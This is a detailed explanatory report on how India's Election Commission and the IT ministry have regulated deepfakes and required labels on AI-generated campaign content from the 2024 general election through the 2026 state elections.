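# India's Election Commission and the labelling of AI-generated campaign material in the 2026 state elections

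## How India runs and polices state elections

On 15 March 2026 the Election Commission of India (the Commission), the constitutional body that runs national and state elections, announced legislative elections in the states of Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu and West Bengal, and in Puducherry, a small union territory. Its press note of that day, *General Election to the Legislative Assemblies of Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu* (2026), lists about 174 million voters on the rolls, who would elect 824 members at nearly 219,000 polling stations. Much of the note covers routine matters such as wheelchair ramps and the hours when loudspeakers are banned. In a passage on social media, the Commission warned parties against using AI to make deepfakes and told parties, their leaders and candidates to label any AI-generated material they shared for campaigning.

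The warning and the label cover different things. Synthetic content means images, audio or video that AI has generated or materially altered. A deepfake is synthetic content that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. During the 2024 general election, consultancies cloned candidates' voices with their consent and sent voters personalised messages. On a strict reading these were deepfakes, since the candidates never spoke the words, but such a message is fairly harmless if the candidate endorses it. In April 2024, videos spread in which two film stars, Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh, appeared to take sides in the election. Both actors denied it and went to the police. A label would have fixed any problem with the cloned messages, but the makers of the film-star videos had no reason to add one because it would have defeated the videos' purpose.

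Elections to the legislature of a state, or of a union territory that has one, are called Assembly elections, and each Assembly sits for up to five years. The Commission directs these elections from New Delhi, and a chief electoral officer in each state runs them under its orders. Each district has a district election officer, and a returning officer handles nominations in each constituency. The Commission also sends observers from the civil service and the police. Each state and district has a Media Certification and Monitoring Committee, which approves political advertisements on electronic media before they run (pre-certification) and monitors the media for violations.

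### Article 324 and the power to issue directions

Article 324 of the Constitution gives the Commission the "superintendence, direction and control" of elections to Parliament and the state legislatures. Article 327 lets Parliament legislate on the same subject, and its main law on campaigns is the Representation of the People Act, 1951. The Act has no provision on AI, so whether the Commission may order a party to label a video depends on what Article 324 permits where legislation doesn't cover a matter, which Indian judges have been working out since the 1970s.

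The newest ruling came from the Supreme Court of India (2026) on 27 May, after the five elections were over. The case concerned how the Commission had re-verified the state of Bihar's electoral roll, not AI. The petitioners argued that Article 324 operates only in the gaps that legislation leaves, and that Parliament had left no gap on electoral rolls. Counsel for the Commission replied that it can still act after Parliament legislates, as long as it does not breach the law. The judges agreed with the petitioners that the Commission cannot override an express statutory command, but called the rest of their argument "legally untenable".

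To reach this conclusion, the judges reviewed earlier rulings. In *Mohinder Singh Gill* (1978), the Court had held that the Commission must conform to valid election law, but that where such law is silent, Article 324 is a "reservoir of power" for securing free and fair elections. *A.C. Jose* (1984) set a limit on that power. The Commission had introduced voting machines although the Act and the rules provided for ballot papers, and the Court held that it could not replace their system with its own. A year later, in *Kanhiya Lal Omar*, the Court upheld the Election Symbols Order of 1968, a set of rules on party symbols that the Commission itself had issued. The Court observed that a direction under Article 324 may be an order to one individual or "a precept which many may have to follow". In a 2002 case, the Court added that where there is no legislation on a subject, the Commission can issue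 directions until there is.

A labelling order looks much more like the symbols rules than the voting machines. The Act neither requires nor forbids labels on synthetic content, so the Commission does not contradict it by asking for them. A party might still object on free speech grounds, but that is a separate argument from the one about Article 324. The Article does not provide a penalty. The judges in *Kanhiya Lal Omar* also remarked that not every norm that sets a rule of conduct is legislation, and a party does not commit a crime merely by ignoring a bare direction.

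### The Model Code of Conduct

The Model Code of Conduct, the rules of campaign behaviour that bind parties, candidates and governments during an election, has the same weakness. Parliament never enacted it. Saritha's (2025) slides for the Commission's training institute, *The Model Code of Conduct*, define it as norms that evolved with the consensus of the political parties and that the Commission enforces.

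The Code takes effect when the Commission announces the schedule, so in 2026 it applied from 15 March. It covers the whole of each state and also applies to the central government's announcements about those states. Under the Election Commission of India's press note, it also applies to anything parties and candidates post online. Citizens can report breaches through a phone app, cVIGIL, which records the place and time of a photograph or video so that a flying squad can find the spot. Users are promised a status report within 100 minutes. The design suits illegal posters and cash handouts, but not deepfakes, which have no physical location for a squad to visit.

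Sources differ on how breaches of the Code are punished. Saritha tells trainees that people generally take the Code to be self-regulatory, but that violating it "largely attracts penal action". Newslaundry (2024), an Indian news site, describes the Code as legally non-enforceable and any punishment that cites it as vulnerable in court. Both descriptions can be true, because some of what the Code forbids is also illegal. A party that hands out money, for example, breaks both the Code and the law on corrupt practices, and the penalty comes from the law. Where only the Code or a direction of the Commission forbids the conduct, as with an unlabelled but otherwise lawful AI video, the Commission can use only its own sanctions.

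Before imposing these sanctions, the Commission ordinarily sends a notice and offers a hearing, according to Casemine's *Violations of the Model Code of Conduct in India*, a commentary on a legal database. It may then censure or reprimand the offender or prohibit that person from campaigning. A heavier sanction is available under paragraph 16A of the Symbols Order, which the Commission inserted on 18 February 1994. The paragraph, as reproduced in Indian Kanoon's *Section 16A in Election Symbols (Reservation and Allotment) Order, 1968*, allows the Commission to suspend or withdraw the recognition of a party that fails to observe the Code or to follow the Commission's "lawful directions and instructions". That phrase would seem to cover an order to label synthetic content, even though the Code itself does not mention such content.

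Recognition as a national or state party includes the exclusive use of an election symbol, which many voters rely on to find their party on the ballot. Losing recognition would be so damaging that paragraph 16A is hard to use. Newslaundry points out that withdrawing it during an election would lead to long legal proceedings, while the Commission has to finish the election on time. The paragraph also doesn't cover unrecognised parties or anonymous supporters. The Commission mostly cannot deregister a party either, because the Supreme Court, as Casemine notes, has curtailed its power to do so. In practice, the Commission can respond to a missing label on a thirty-second clip with a letter, a rebuke or perhaps a ban of some days on campaigning by the politician responsible.

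### False and anonymous material under the 1951 Act

The Representation of the People Act does carry real penalties, but Parliament drafted the relevant provisions for pamphlets, rumours and television.

The "corrupt practices" listed in Section 123 include publishing a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct. The statement must come from a candidate, a candidate's agent, or someone acting with the consent of the candidate or the election agent. The publisher must believe it is false or not believe it is true, and it must be reasonably calculated to harm the other candidate's prospects. A rival's deepfake of a candidate taking a bribe would fit well. The videos of the two film stars would not, because a fabricated endorsement is not a statement about a candidate's character. The bribery video would not qualify either if a supporter acting independently had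 made it. A losing candidate or a voter can file an election petition in the High Court, which can declare the election void. Petitions are filed after the result, so this procedure cannot remove a video before people vote.

Section 126 prohibits the display of election matter by television or similar apparatus in the polling area during the silence period, the 48 hours that end with the close of voting. "Election matter" is anything intended or calculated to influence or affect the result, and the ban applies whether or not the material is true. A breach can bring up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. Where a state votes in several phases, some constituencies may be in the silence period while politicians are still holding rallies in others, and a post on a national party's account reaches both. The Commission set up a committee to study the section in the light of social media. After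 the committee reported in January 2019, the Commission advised parties on 15 March to observe the silence on all forms of media. This was again advice, and it left the wording of the statute unchanged.

The closest precedent for the AI label is section 127A, which requires every election pamphlet, poster, placard or banner to show the name and address of its printer and publisher. Violators face up to six months in prison, a fine of up to 2,000 rupees, or both. In a press note of 10 April 2024, *ECI cracks down on anonymous political hoardings*, the Election Commission of India directed all states to require the same identification on hoardings, the large outdoor billboards. It had received complaints about unsigned ones on sites under municipal control. The order made printers, publishers and the contractors who rent out the space responsible. A week earlier, Delhi's municipal corporation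 had gone further by banning advertisements against any party or candidate on its own sites, while still allowing those in favour.

The Commission gave two reasons for the duty. The name lets officials charge the cost of a poster to the right campaign, and it lets them hold someone responsible if the content breaks the Code or the law. A label that reads only "AI-Generated" serves neither purpose, because it gives viewers useful information about how a clip was made but doesn't identify who is responsible for it. The older duty doesn't prevent fabrication either, since a printer can put a name and address under false content. But Parliament enacted a penalty for breaching that duty, while the labelling instruction in the March 2026 press note specifies no penalty.

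### Social media rules before AI

The Commission issued its first instructions on social media in October 2013. The Election Commission of India's *Social Media & Fakes News* (2024), a set of training slides for returning officers, describes the expanded rules as of August 2024. Candidates must declare their authentic accounts when they file their nominations. They must include the cost of online campaigning in their election accounts, including the salaries of the people who run the pages. Because the Commission classes social media as electronic media, political advertisements there need pre-certification, as they do on television.

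An exception in the same slides greatly weakens that last rule. Political messages, photographs and videos that anyone, including a party or candidate, posts on a blog or their own account do not count as political advertisements. So a party must submit a video to a committee before running it in paid space, but can post the same video to its millions of followers without doing so. The Commission relied on the Model Code and on people monitoring feeds afterwards to police ordinary posts. On 25 February 2019 it added a social media expert to the state and district monitoring committees. The expert helps to certify advertisements, scans platforms for paid news (political publicity passed off as journalism), reports daily on candidates' spending on online advertising and handles complaints about violations.

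A month later, the major platforms drew up a Voluntary Code of Ethics through an industry body, the Internet and Mobile Association of India. The code took effect on 20 March 2019 and has applied to every general and Assembly election since. The slides list the signatories as X (then Twitter), Google, Facebook, WhatsApp, ShareChat and Koo, an Indian rival of Twitter that has since closed. The companies agreed to run voter-education campaigns and to keep a high-priority channel open for cases that the Commission reports. They also agreed to a system for the Commission to notify them of possible breaches of section 126 and other electoral laws, and to ensure that political advertisements on their services are pre-certified. Because the code is voluntary, a company that fails to follow it breaks no law. Platforms' legal duties come from separate rules under the Information Technology Act.

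Officials also had a process for responding to false stories. The slides allow three hours for an immediate response and 24 for a detailed one when the facts need investigation. When a claim spread that Indians living abroad could vote online, officials published a correction, circulated it through the media and had the police open a criminal case. This works tolerably for a claim about voting procedure, on which the Commission is the authority. It is harder to see how a district official would establish within three hours whether a politician really spoke the words in a recording.

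Some of the law in the training was out of date. The slides, dated 31 August 2024, list provisions that officials could use against hate speech online. The list includes section 66A of the Information Technology Act, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2015, and several sections of a penal code that had ceased to be in force two months before the date on the slides.

The Voluntary Code mentions labels only in the platforms' promise to help make paid political advertisements transparent, using labels and disclosure tools they already had. The Code did not require a label on a synthetic video that a party posted for free on its own account, and no committee had to review such a video before it was posted.

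## The Commission's first three AI advisories, May 2024 to October 2025

The Election Commission issued three advisories on AI between May 2024 and October 2025, each in the middle of a campaign. An advisory is a written direction to the parties under Article 324. In May 2024 the Commission told parties not to post deepfakes. It first asked for labels in January 2025, and in October 2025 it specified how large they had to be.

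### AI in the 2024 general election

Indians elected a new lower house of Parliament in seven phases between 19 April and 1 June 2024. Parties reportedly spent about $50 million on authorised AI-generated content, according to New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India’s Elections* (2024). In Tamil Nadu, a digital avatar of M. Karunanidhi, a politician and poet who died in 2018, appeared at several events. His rival J. Jayalalithaa, who died in 2016, was also recreated with AI. In West Bengal, the Communist Party of India (Marxist) released an AI video of Buddhadeb Bhattacharjee, a former chief minister who was 80 and too ill to appear in public.

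In *India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections*, Gupta and Mathews (2024) object that such videos exploit the likenesses of old or dead people without their consent and may manipulate voters' emotions. The objection about consent is serious for the dead, who cannot give it. But the avatars could have deceived few people, since Tamil voters knew that Karunanidhi was dead.

Other uses were fairly ordinary campaign work. The BJP, Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party, used an AI tool called Bhashini to translate his Hindi speeches into regional languages as he spoke. In Rajasthan, its volunteers received WhatsApp videos in which a party leader greeted each of them by name, with a cloned voice and lip movements matched to the words. Parties also often used AI to mock their opponents. In February 2024, Congress, the main opposition party, put Modi's face on a singer's body and used a clone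 of his voice to sing a song called "Thief". The BJP replied with an AI video of the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi.

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 37 people in India, including political consultants, influencers, advertisers, fact-checkers and journalists, in June 2024, just after the voting. The researchers sorted AI depictions of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden and whether the depiction promoted or attacked its subject. They found that the Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people rather than deceive them, and often made the AI obvious to reduce their legal and reputational risks. Some added a label or watermark, but more often a cartoonish or unnaturally perfect look showed that AI had been used.

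The interviews are limited because someone who makes deceptive deepfakes for a party has little reason to tell a researcher. There was certainly demand for such deepfakes. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs a synthetic media firm, told New Lines Magazine that he had refused some 50 to 70 unsavoury requests since the previous year. One client had a genuine and damaging video of its own candidate and wanted a convincing deepfake of it so the campaign could discredit the real one. Other would-be customers, according to Gupta and Mathews, asked for fabricated audio of opponents making gaffes or for opponents' faces on explicit images. Jadoun's refusals don't show how many such orders other firms accepted.

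The best-known deceptive clips were the deepfakes of the two film stars. In the original footage, Ranveer Singh praised Modi. The fake had him criticise Modi and ended with the Congress symbol and an appeal to vote for the party. A party helped spread at least one of these fakes. *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* (Waghre, 2026) reports that a Congress representative amplified a synthetic video of an actor praising the party. By September 2024 there had been no official news of either star's complaint.

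The altered video that caused the most trouble was probably not made with AI. In late April a clip spread in which Amit Shah, the home minister, seemed to announce an end to the quotas that reserve government jobs and university places for disadvantaged castes and tribes. Shah blamed Congress. Firstpost's *EC cracks whip on deepfakes amid Lok Sabha polls* (2024) calls the clip a deepfake, but New Lines Magazine reports that someone had simply edited a real speech. In another clip, Yogi Adityanath, the chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, appeared to criticise Modi. The state's police called it an "AI generated, deepfake", but fact-checkers traced it to different parts of one genuine recording.

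Police quickly arrested at least nine people over the Shah clip, including six from Congress's social media teams. Delhi's police, who answer to Shah's ministry, detained a national social media coordinator of the party. Police in Uttar Pradesh arrested a man whose post of the Adityanath clip had drawn about 3,000 views and 11 likes, and accused him of offences punishable by up to seven years in prison. In Kolkata, police ordered two users to delete a synthetic video of Mamata Banerjee, the chief minister of West Bengal, dancing on a stage. Modi reposted a near-identical video of himself that appeared at the same time and called it a delight.

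In all three places the police answered to the politician in the video. These cases are too few to establish bias, and some of the arrests over the Shah clip were in Telangana, which Congress governed. But they show that police were already using criminal law against people who shared altered videos, whether or not AI had produced them, and that the response depended a good deal on who was offended.

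Fact-checkers found that synthetic media made up a small part of the false material they handled. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, published 258 fact checks between March and the end of May 2024, of which 12, or under 5 per cent, concerned AI-generated images or videos. Gupta and Mathews cite 2 per cent from Project Shakti, a fact-checking effort run by Google. Journalists choose which claims to check, so these shares are an indirect measure of what voters saw.

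WhatsApp is harder to measure because its messages are encrypted, so researchers have to ask users to donate them. Gupta and Mathews cite a study of 500 mobile internet users in Uttar Pradesh, in which about 1 per cent of 1,858 viral messages contained AI-generated content. Garimella, in *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, had found even less before the election. About 400 villagers in northern and central India donated the contents of their groups, and Garimella examined more than 2,000 items that WhatsApp had marked as "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023. Fewer than a dozen were recognisably AI-generated. They included pictures of a splendid railway station supposedly built in the town of Ayodhya and a muscular monk delivering hate speech against Muslims.

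Garimella's sample was not representative, and people checked the items by eye, so a good fake could have passed as real. Audio is particularly hard to check. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, headed by Pamposh Raina, ran a WhatsApp tipline for suspicious clips during the election. Raina (2024), in *Year of elections*, reports that the unit saw few deepfakes but many ordinary videos with a synthetic voice added, and that detection tools struggle with such voices over music or noise. The true share of AI material was therefore probably somewhat higher than the counts suggest, but it would have to be many times higher to change the overall conclusion. Raina also told reporters that simple editing accounted for most of what people sent to the tipline (BusinessWorld, *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*).

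DGAP, a German foreign-policy institute, reported a higher number, identifying 62 separate cases of AI use in 1,536 news articles from January to June 2024. That count covers only what journalists chose to report, and it includes harmless uses such as translation. It is consistent with the low shares on WhatsApp, and together the figures suggest that AI was a very visible part of the campaign but a minor source of its falsehoods. Some of the ugliest material involved no AI, so no rule about AI would have covered it. The BJP used conventional animation for campaign videos that Waghre calls blatantly Islamophobic.

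### The advisory of 6 May 2024

In February 2024, well before voting began, 15 organisations and more than 200 individuals published an open letter urging the parties to promise not to make deceptive synthetic media. No party made the promise. In March, *Joint Letters to ECI and Platform Companies on Generative AI* (2024), from the digital-rights group SFLC.in, asked the Chief Election Commissioner to intervene urgently.

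A petition in the Delhi High Court finally produced a deadline. Lawyers Voice, a lawyers' group, wanted the judges to order the Commission to draw up guidelines against deepfakes. Greater Kashmir's *Delhi High Court declines to interfere in deepfake video circulation case* reports that the group's counsel proposed that officials certify political content on social media, as they already did for traditional media. This would have closed the large exception for unpaid posts on a party's own account. The judges thought the proposal impractical because politicians talk to voters in so many settings.

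On 2 May the court disposed of the case. According to NDTV, the judges said they could not devise a policy in the middle of an election and trusted the Commission to deal with the matter. They told Lawyers Voice to put its case to the Commission directly. According to National Herald's *Delhi HC disposes of PIL on deepfake videos*, they also asked the Commission to take appropriate action by 6 May. The Commission issued its advisory that day, when two of the seven phases of voting were already over.

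*ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024), the Election Commission of India's press note about the advisory, appears to ban all deepfake audio and video, telling parties to refrain from publishing and circulating it. The Commission's training slides from that August set out the directions more fully, and the ban there is narrower, covering only deepfakes "which violate the provisions of extant rules and regulations". Parties must not let their accounts publish these. Another direction forbids synthetic material that "reasonably appears to be authentic or true" and dishonestly or fraudulently deceives the recipient.

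Under this wording, a candidate could still use a clone of his or her own voice in messages to voters, and a party could still use an avatar of a dead leader, unless another law prohibited it. The Commission was largely telling parties to obey laws that already bound them. It listed these in the press note, including the Information Technology Act, the penal code, the election statutes and the IT Rules of 2021, which set the duties of online platforms. It also gave instructions that had little to do with AI, such as not to post content derogatory to women, use children in campaigns or show harm to animals.

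The main new requirement was that parties remove offending content within three hours of learning about it. They also had to identify and warn the person responsible within their ranks, and report unlawful posts and fake accounts to the platform. If the platform left them up, the party could go to the Grievance Appellate Committee, which hears appeals against platforms' decisions under the IT Rules.

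As Waghre points out, the Commission did not define being notified or set out a procedure for notifying a party. If any complaint from a rival starts the three-hour period, parties can overwhelm each other with complaints. If only a letter from the Commission starts it, the clip may already have circulated for a day or more. Requiring notice makes even less sense when a party posted the deepfake itself and so knew of it from the start, a problem the *Indian Express* raised in an analysis summarised by Firstpost.

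That analysis also noted that a warning to the person responsible seemed a toothless sanction, and that the Commission had not mentioned WhatsApp, which has more than 500 million users in India. The Commission could not easily have filled that gap with a direction to parties, because a party cannot recall a video that thousands of people have already forwarded, whereas deleting a post from its X account removes it for everyone who follows the link.

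The Commission did have a procedure for complaints to platforms, but it was slow by comparison. According to the Election Commission of India's slides, a district's monitoring committee reports a violation to the state's chief electoral officer. That office passes it to the Commission's nodal officers, the designated contacts for this task, and only they may approach the platform. Each request must name the clause that the post violates, and a clip in a regional language needs an English translation of its transcript. These requirements are sensible safeguards against hasty censorship, but they make it unlikely that a fake posted late in the evening will be removed by morning.

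### The Maharashtra clips and the first request for labels

Such a case arose six months later, during the November 2024 Assembly election in Maharashtra, the state that includes Mumbai. On the night before the vote, the BJP's official account published four posts between 10:58 and 11:04 pm. The party presented them as leaked audio conversations that implicated several people, including a member of a rival party, in a scam. Waghre reports, based on analyses by the fact-checking organisations BOOM and Logically Facts, that at least three of the clips appear to be AI-generated.

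The posts appeared during the silence period, hours before polling stations opened, which left the people accused almost no time to reply. They were on an official party account, so the May advisory clearly covered them. If the analyses are right, they were also synthetic content of a kind that Daepp and colleagues classify as both hidden and derogatory, which had been uncommon in the general election. Waghre found no public evidence that the Commission acted, and the posts were still up in January 2026.

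Perhaps nobody gave the BJP what the Commission would count as notice, though two fact-checkers had published their doubts. The Commission could act against online campaign material, as it had in April 2024 when it directed X to take down posts. Waghre mentions its silence over Maharashtra alongside the opposition's broader allegations that it favours the BJP. This one case does not prove partisanship, because a slow or timid regulator would also have stayed silent. Either way, the parties learned that such a clip could stay online without visible consequences.

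The Commission issued its next advisory on 16 January 2025, during the campaign for the Delhi Assembly election of 5 February. The Aam Aadmi Party (AAP) governed the territory and the BJP was trying to unseat it. AAP used AI freely in its campaign. One video showed B.R. Ambedkar, the principal drafter of India's constitution, who died in 1956, blessing the party's leader, Arvind Kejriwal. AAP also posted hostile AI videos of Modi and Shah on 10 and 13 January, and Delhi police registered a first information report (FIR), the record that opens a criminal investigation, over them, according to Deccan Herald (2025). Free Press Journal's *'Maintain Transparency And Accountability'* (2025) puts the total at five FIRs against the party, four of them for AI-generated videos and photographs of Modi, Shah and other BJP leaders.

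In the advisory, the Commission observed that AI could now produce highly convincing images, video and audio that could influence "voter opinion and trust". It repeated that parties should not use manipulated content to spread misinformation. It advised parties, their leaders, candidates and star campaigners (prominent speakers whom a party nominates to tour on its behalf) to "take necessary measures for prominent labelling" of synthetic content that they shared for campaigning. According to National Herald's *Transparency on AI use in poll campaigns*, the duty covered any material that AI had generated or significantly altered. The label could be a phrase such as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content". Advertisements and other promotional material needed a disclaimer wherever they used synthetic content.

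In May 2024 the Commission had tried only to suppress deception. Now harmless synthetic content, such as the Ambedkar video and the clip of Modi singing, needed a label too. Parties were not used to labelling. Archis Chowdhury of BOOM had told New Lines Magazine that most of the satirical AI clips of 2024 carried no label or disclaimer. However, the Commission did not specify the label's size, position or duration, so small grey letters in a corner were arguably enough if the party considered them prominent.

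The Commission referred to its May advisory but not to any violation of it. As Waghre notes, it did not mention Maharashtra, although the facts were public. A label would have defeated the purpose of those clips, as with the film-star videos. The useful rules there were the ban on deception and the three-hour takedown, and the Commission left both as vague as before.

### The advisory of 24 October 2025

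The next big test was the election in Bihar, an eastern state of well over 100 million people. On 16 September, the local site Patna Press was already reporting in *India’s Election Commission Mandates Labels on AI-Generated Election Videos and Images* (2025) that the Commission had made labels compulsory for the coming election. The Commission announced the schedule on 6 October, which brought the Model Code into force. Three days later, in *ECI directs political parties to adhere to MCC and relevant guidelines* (2025), it repeated the January request almost word for word. It added that it was keeping a strict watch on social media and would deal strictly with violations.

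Within about two weeks, the Commission decided that this was not enough, and on 24 October, with the campaign well under way, it issued a much more detailed advisory to all recognised national and state parties. It said it was acting because the misuse of "hyper-realistic synthetically generated information" was "contaminating the level-playing field". It mentioned depictions of political leaders delivering electorally sensitive messages, but gave no example. The term "synthetically generated information" and the idea of a label with a minimum size both came from draft rules for online platforms that the IT ministry had published two days earlier.

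*Contaminating level-playing field* (Joy, 2025) quotes the main clause, under which any synthetically generated or AI-altered image, audio or video used for campaigning "shall bear a clear, prominent, and legible label". The Commission listed the same three notations as in January and introduced them with "such as", so a party may use an equivalent. The clause does not mention language, but a Hindi label would presumably be acceptable, and in Bihar it would be far more useful than an English one.

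The label must cover at least 10 per cent of the visible display area. A label running the full width of the video would be 192 pixels high on a vertical phone video of 1080 by 1920 pixels, and 108 pixels high on a horizontal video of 1920 by 1080. On a phone with a screen 15 centimetres tall, the label on a full-screen vertical video would be 1.5 centimetres high. A label that size is hard to overlook, but it is also large enough to spoil the look of a poster, which gives designers a reason to avoid AI or skip the label.

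On video, the label must appear at the top of the screen. Morung Express' *ECI asks Bihar parties to disclose if campaign content is AI-generated* gives the original wording as "part of the top hand of the screen", which is unclear but almost certainly means this. The clause sets an area for the video label but no duration, so a party could show a huge label for only the first second and argue that it had complied. It is also unclear whether the 10 per cent refers to the lettering or to the band behind it. If it refers to the band, the words can be quite small as long as they are legible.

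For audio, the label must take up the first 10 per cent of the running time. That is three seconds of a 30-second clip, about right for a short spoken notice, but the proportion works badly at other lengths. A ten-minute speech would need a minute of disclosure, so a party would have to repeat the notice or read it very slowly. A five-second voice note would leave half a second, too little to say "AI-generated" at a normal speed. A fixed minimum, such as three seconds at the start of any clip, would have been simpler.

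The two measures also leave a gap for real videos with a synthetic voice added, which Raina's unit found in 2024 to be a common form of manipulation. The October clause treats these as videos, so they need a label on the screen but not in the audio. People who listen without watching, or who cannot read, would miss the label.

The Commission also required each item to disclose the name of the entity responsible for generating it, "in the metadata or accompanying caption". This supplied the name missing from a bare "AI-Generated" label, but less reliably than the 1951 Act does for posters. A poster's reader can see the publisher's name, whereas metadata is stored inside a file and can be seen only with the right tool. Messaging apps and social networks commonly strip metadata when they compress a file, and captions disappear when a user saves a video and uploads it again. After a clip has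 been through a few WhatsApp groups, the band across the picture may be all that remains, so it would have been better to put the name there. The clause is also unclear on whether the responsible entity is the party that ordered the clip or the consultancy that made it.

Another clause, on likeness, bars parties from publishing or forwarding content that "is unlawful and misrepresents the identity, appearance, or voice" of a person without consent, in a way reasonably likely to mislead or deceive voters. Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* (2025) summarises this as a strict ban on misleading misrepresentation without consent. The text as Joy and Morung Express report it is weaker, because it joins "unlawful" and "misrepresents" with "and". Read literally, it forbids a deceptive deepfake only if the deepfake is also unlawful for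 some other reason, which would add nothing to existing law. The Commission probably meant "or", but a party's lawyer could still argue for the literal reading.

Even on the stronger reading, the test is whether a clip deceives people. Satire that nobody would take for real passes, with or without consent. The avatars of Karunanidhi and Jayalalithaa would probably pass for the same reason.

The takedown clause, by contrast, is too broad. Under the clause, as Joy reports it, a party should remove "any instance" of synthetic or AI-altered media, misinformation or manipulated content from its official accounts within three hours of its "being noticed or reported". Read literally, this covers a properly labelled AI cartoon, which the main clause plainly allows. Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025) sensibly takes it to mean misleading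 content. Adding "reported" helps a little, since a party can no longer delay removal by choosing not to notice a post. But the Commission still did not state who may report a post, or to whom.

Parties must also keep internal records of all AI-generated material they use in campaigns, including creator details and timestamps, and produce them when the Commission asks. This could be the most useful clause for enforcement, because a timestamp would show when a party made a clip and whether its claim of a leak was false. Its usefulness depends on parties recording the items they would rather hide and on the Commission asking for the records. The clause gives voters, journalists and rival parties no right to see them.

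Deciding how much AI use makes an item "AI-altered" may be the hardest part in practice. The January duty applied to content that AI had significantly altered, but the October clause, as worded in Joy and Morung Express, has no such threshold. Many phones sharpen faces and brighten skies automatically. Editing programs use AI to remove background noise from speeches, and translation tools can produce a speech in fluent Tamil in a politician's own voice. A strict reading would require a label on nearly every campaign photograph, and voters would soon ignore the labels, while a loose reading would let a party call a substantial change minor. The notation "Digitally Enhanced" seems to suit light editing, which suggests that the Commission did want some of it labelled. But the Commission did not attach different consequences to the three notations, so a party that had faked a rival's words could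 choose the mildest.

The advisory took effect immediately. Under Article 324, the Commission also required parties to follow the IT Rules and its own earlier advisories. LatestLY (2025) reports that it repeated their duty to report fake accounts to platforms and to appeal if the platforms did not act. The advisory was to remain in force through all general elections and by-elections "until further orders", so it did not lapse when the Bihar campaign ended. The Commission sent copies to the chief electoral officer of every state. NewsMeter's *EC sets rules for AI and deepfake content in polls* reports that a district election officer in Telangana passed the instructions on to parties and candidates before the Jubilee Hills by-election.

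The Commission addressed the advisory to recognised parties, their candidates and their campaign representatives, and the takedown clause covers only official party accounts. The advisory did not cover supporters who post on their own initiative, or the unofficial pages that parties can use to distance themselves from a message. Waghre describes such surrogates as important in setting India's political agenda online. A stricter rule for official accounts gives parties another reason to rely on surrogates.

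### Labels and AI videos in the Bihar campaign

The most disputed AI video of the Bihar election came out before the October advisory and before the Model Code took effect. In September 2025 the state unit of Congress posted a clip in which Modi's mother, who had died in 2022, appeared to him and criticised his politics. The Patna High Court, Bihar's highest court, ordered the clip's removal on 17 September.

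The Commission's rules would have fit the clip of Modi's mother poorly. People who knew she was dead could hardly mistake it for a recording, so it probably was not likely to deceive the electorate. A label would have told most viewers what they could already see. The clip was offensive because it made a dead woman speak against her son, which none of the three advisories covers. Parties had recreated dead politicians in 2024 with little objection, but those avatars praised the parties that made them.

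Waghre notes that campaigns in Bihar also used AI for personalised outreach and to recreate dead politicians, both familiar uses from 2024. By the Bihar election, the tools for generating images and video had improved considerably, and parties needed less money and skill to use them than eighteen months earlier.

The 2025 evidence on labelling is discouraging, though not specific to Bihar. Official BJP accounts, especially those of the party's Assam and Delhi units, repeatedly posted synthetic material that demonised Muslims and Congress leaders. Waghre found that few if any of these posts followed the Commission's labelling guidelines. This is one analyst's reading of one party's posts, not a count, and many of the posts may predate the 10 per cent rule. But they came after the January request for a prominent label, which any party could have met with a line of text. Opposition parties also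 used AI against Modi, though Waghre did not consider their use similarly divisive.

The Assam BJP's record mattered more than most other units' because Assam was one of the states due to elect a new Assembly in spring 2026.

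## The duties placed on platforms in February 2026

The Commission's advisories bind parties and candidates, but the platforms that carry their posts answer to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which issues the IT Rules. On 10 February 2026, about five weeks before the Commission announced the five elections, MeitY notified an amendment to the Rules on synthetic content, numbered G.S.R. 120(E). It took effect on 20 February, a schedule that *Summary Note* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas, calls "an aggressive timeline". The drafting was also hurried, and on 26 February MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected two passages that cited the code of criminal procedure but left out the penal code.

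The ministry enforces the duties mainly through the threat of losing safe harbour, a platform's legal protection from liability for what its users post. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act grants this protection on conditions, including that the platform carries out its duties under the IT Rules. A company that neglects those duties can lose safe harbour, and a prosecutor or an injured person can then take legal action against it over a user's post. Losing safe harbour carries no fine in itself, and somebody still has to show that the post broke another law, such as the law on defamation. An unlabelled campaign video is often lawful in every other respect, so the threat is rather weak for a missing label, though it is serious for a fake that defames a candidate.

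### Which content the Rules cover

The amendment introduced the legal term "synthetically generated information". According to Nishith Desai Associates (2026), a law firm that commented on the draft, it means audio, images or video created or altered with a computer so that the result "appears to be real, authentic or true". The material must also depict a person or event in a way that people are likely to perceive as "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the definition excludes AI-generated text, so the amendment does not require a label on a candidate's speech written by a chatbot.

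SCC Online (2026), a legal publisher, lists the exemptions. Routine or good-faith editing, such as colour adjustment, noise reduction or compression, is exempt if it doesn't materially change the substance or meaning. Documents, presentations and training materials are exempt unless they amount to false records. Using software solely to improve accessibility, clarity, translation or searchability is also exempt, provided that it doesn't alter a material part of the original. The Commission's advisory of October 2025 has no such exemptions, so a party may have to label lightly edited material even though the platform does not.

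The two sets of rules also differ on satire. The Commission wants a label on any AI-generated campaign image, however absurd. The IT Rules cover only realistic material, so an obvious cartoon of Modi or Rahul Gandhi needs no label from the platform. Nishith Desai Associates expect disputes over satire and re-enactments, because viewers differ in how well they can tell such material from reality. Avatars of dead politicians are also hard to classify. A good avatar of Karunanidhi may look exactly like him, but it is arguable whether it "appears to be real" to Tamil voters, who know he is dead.

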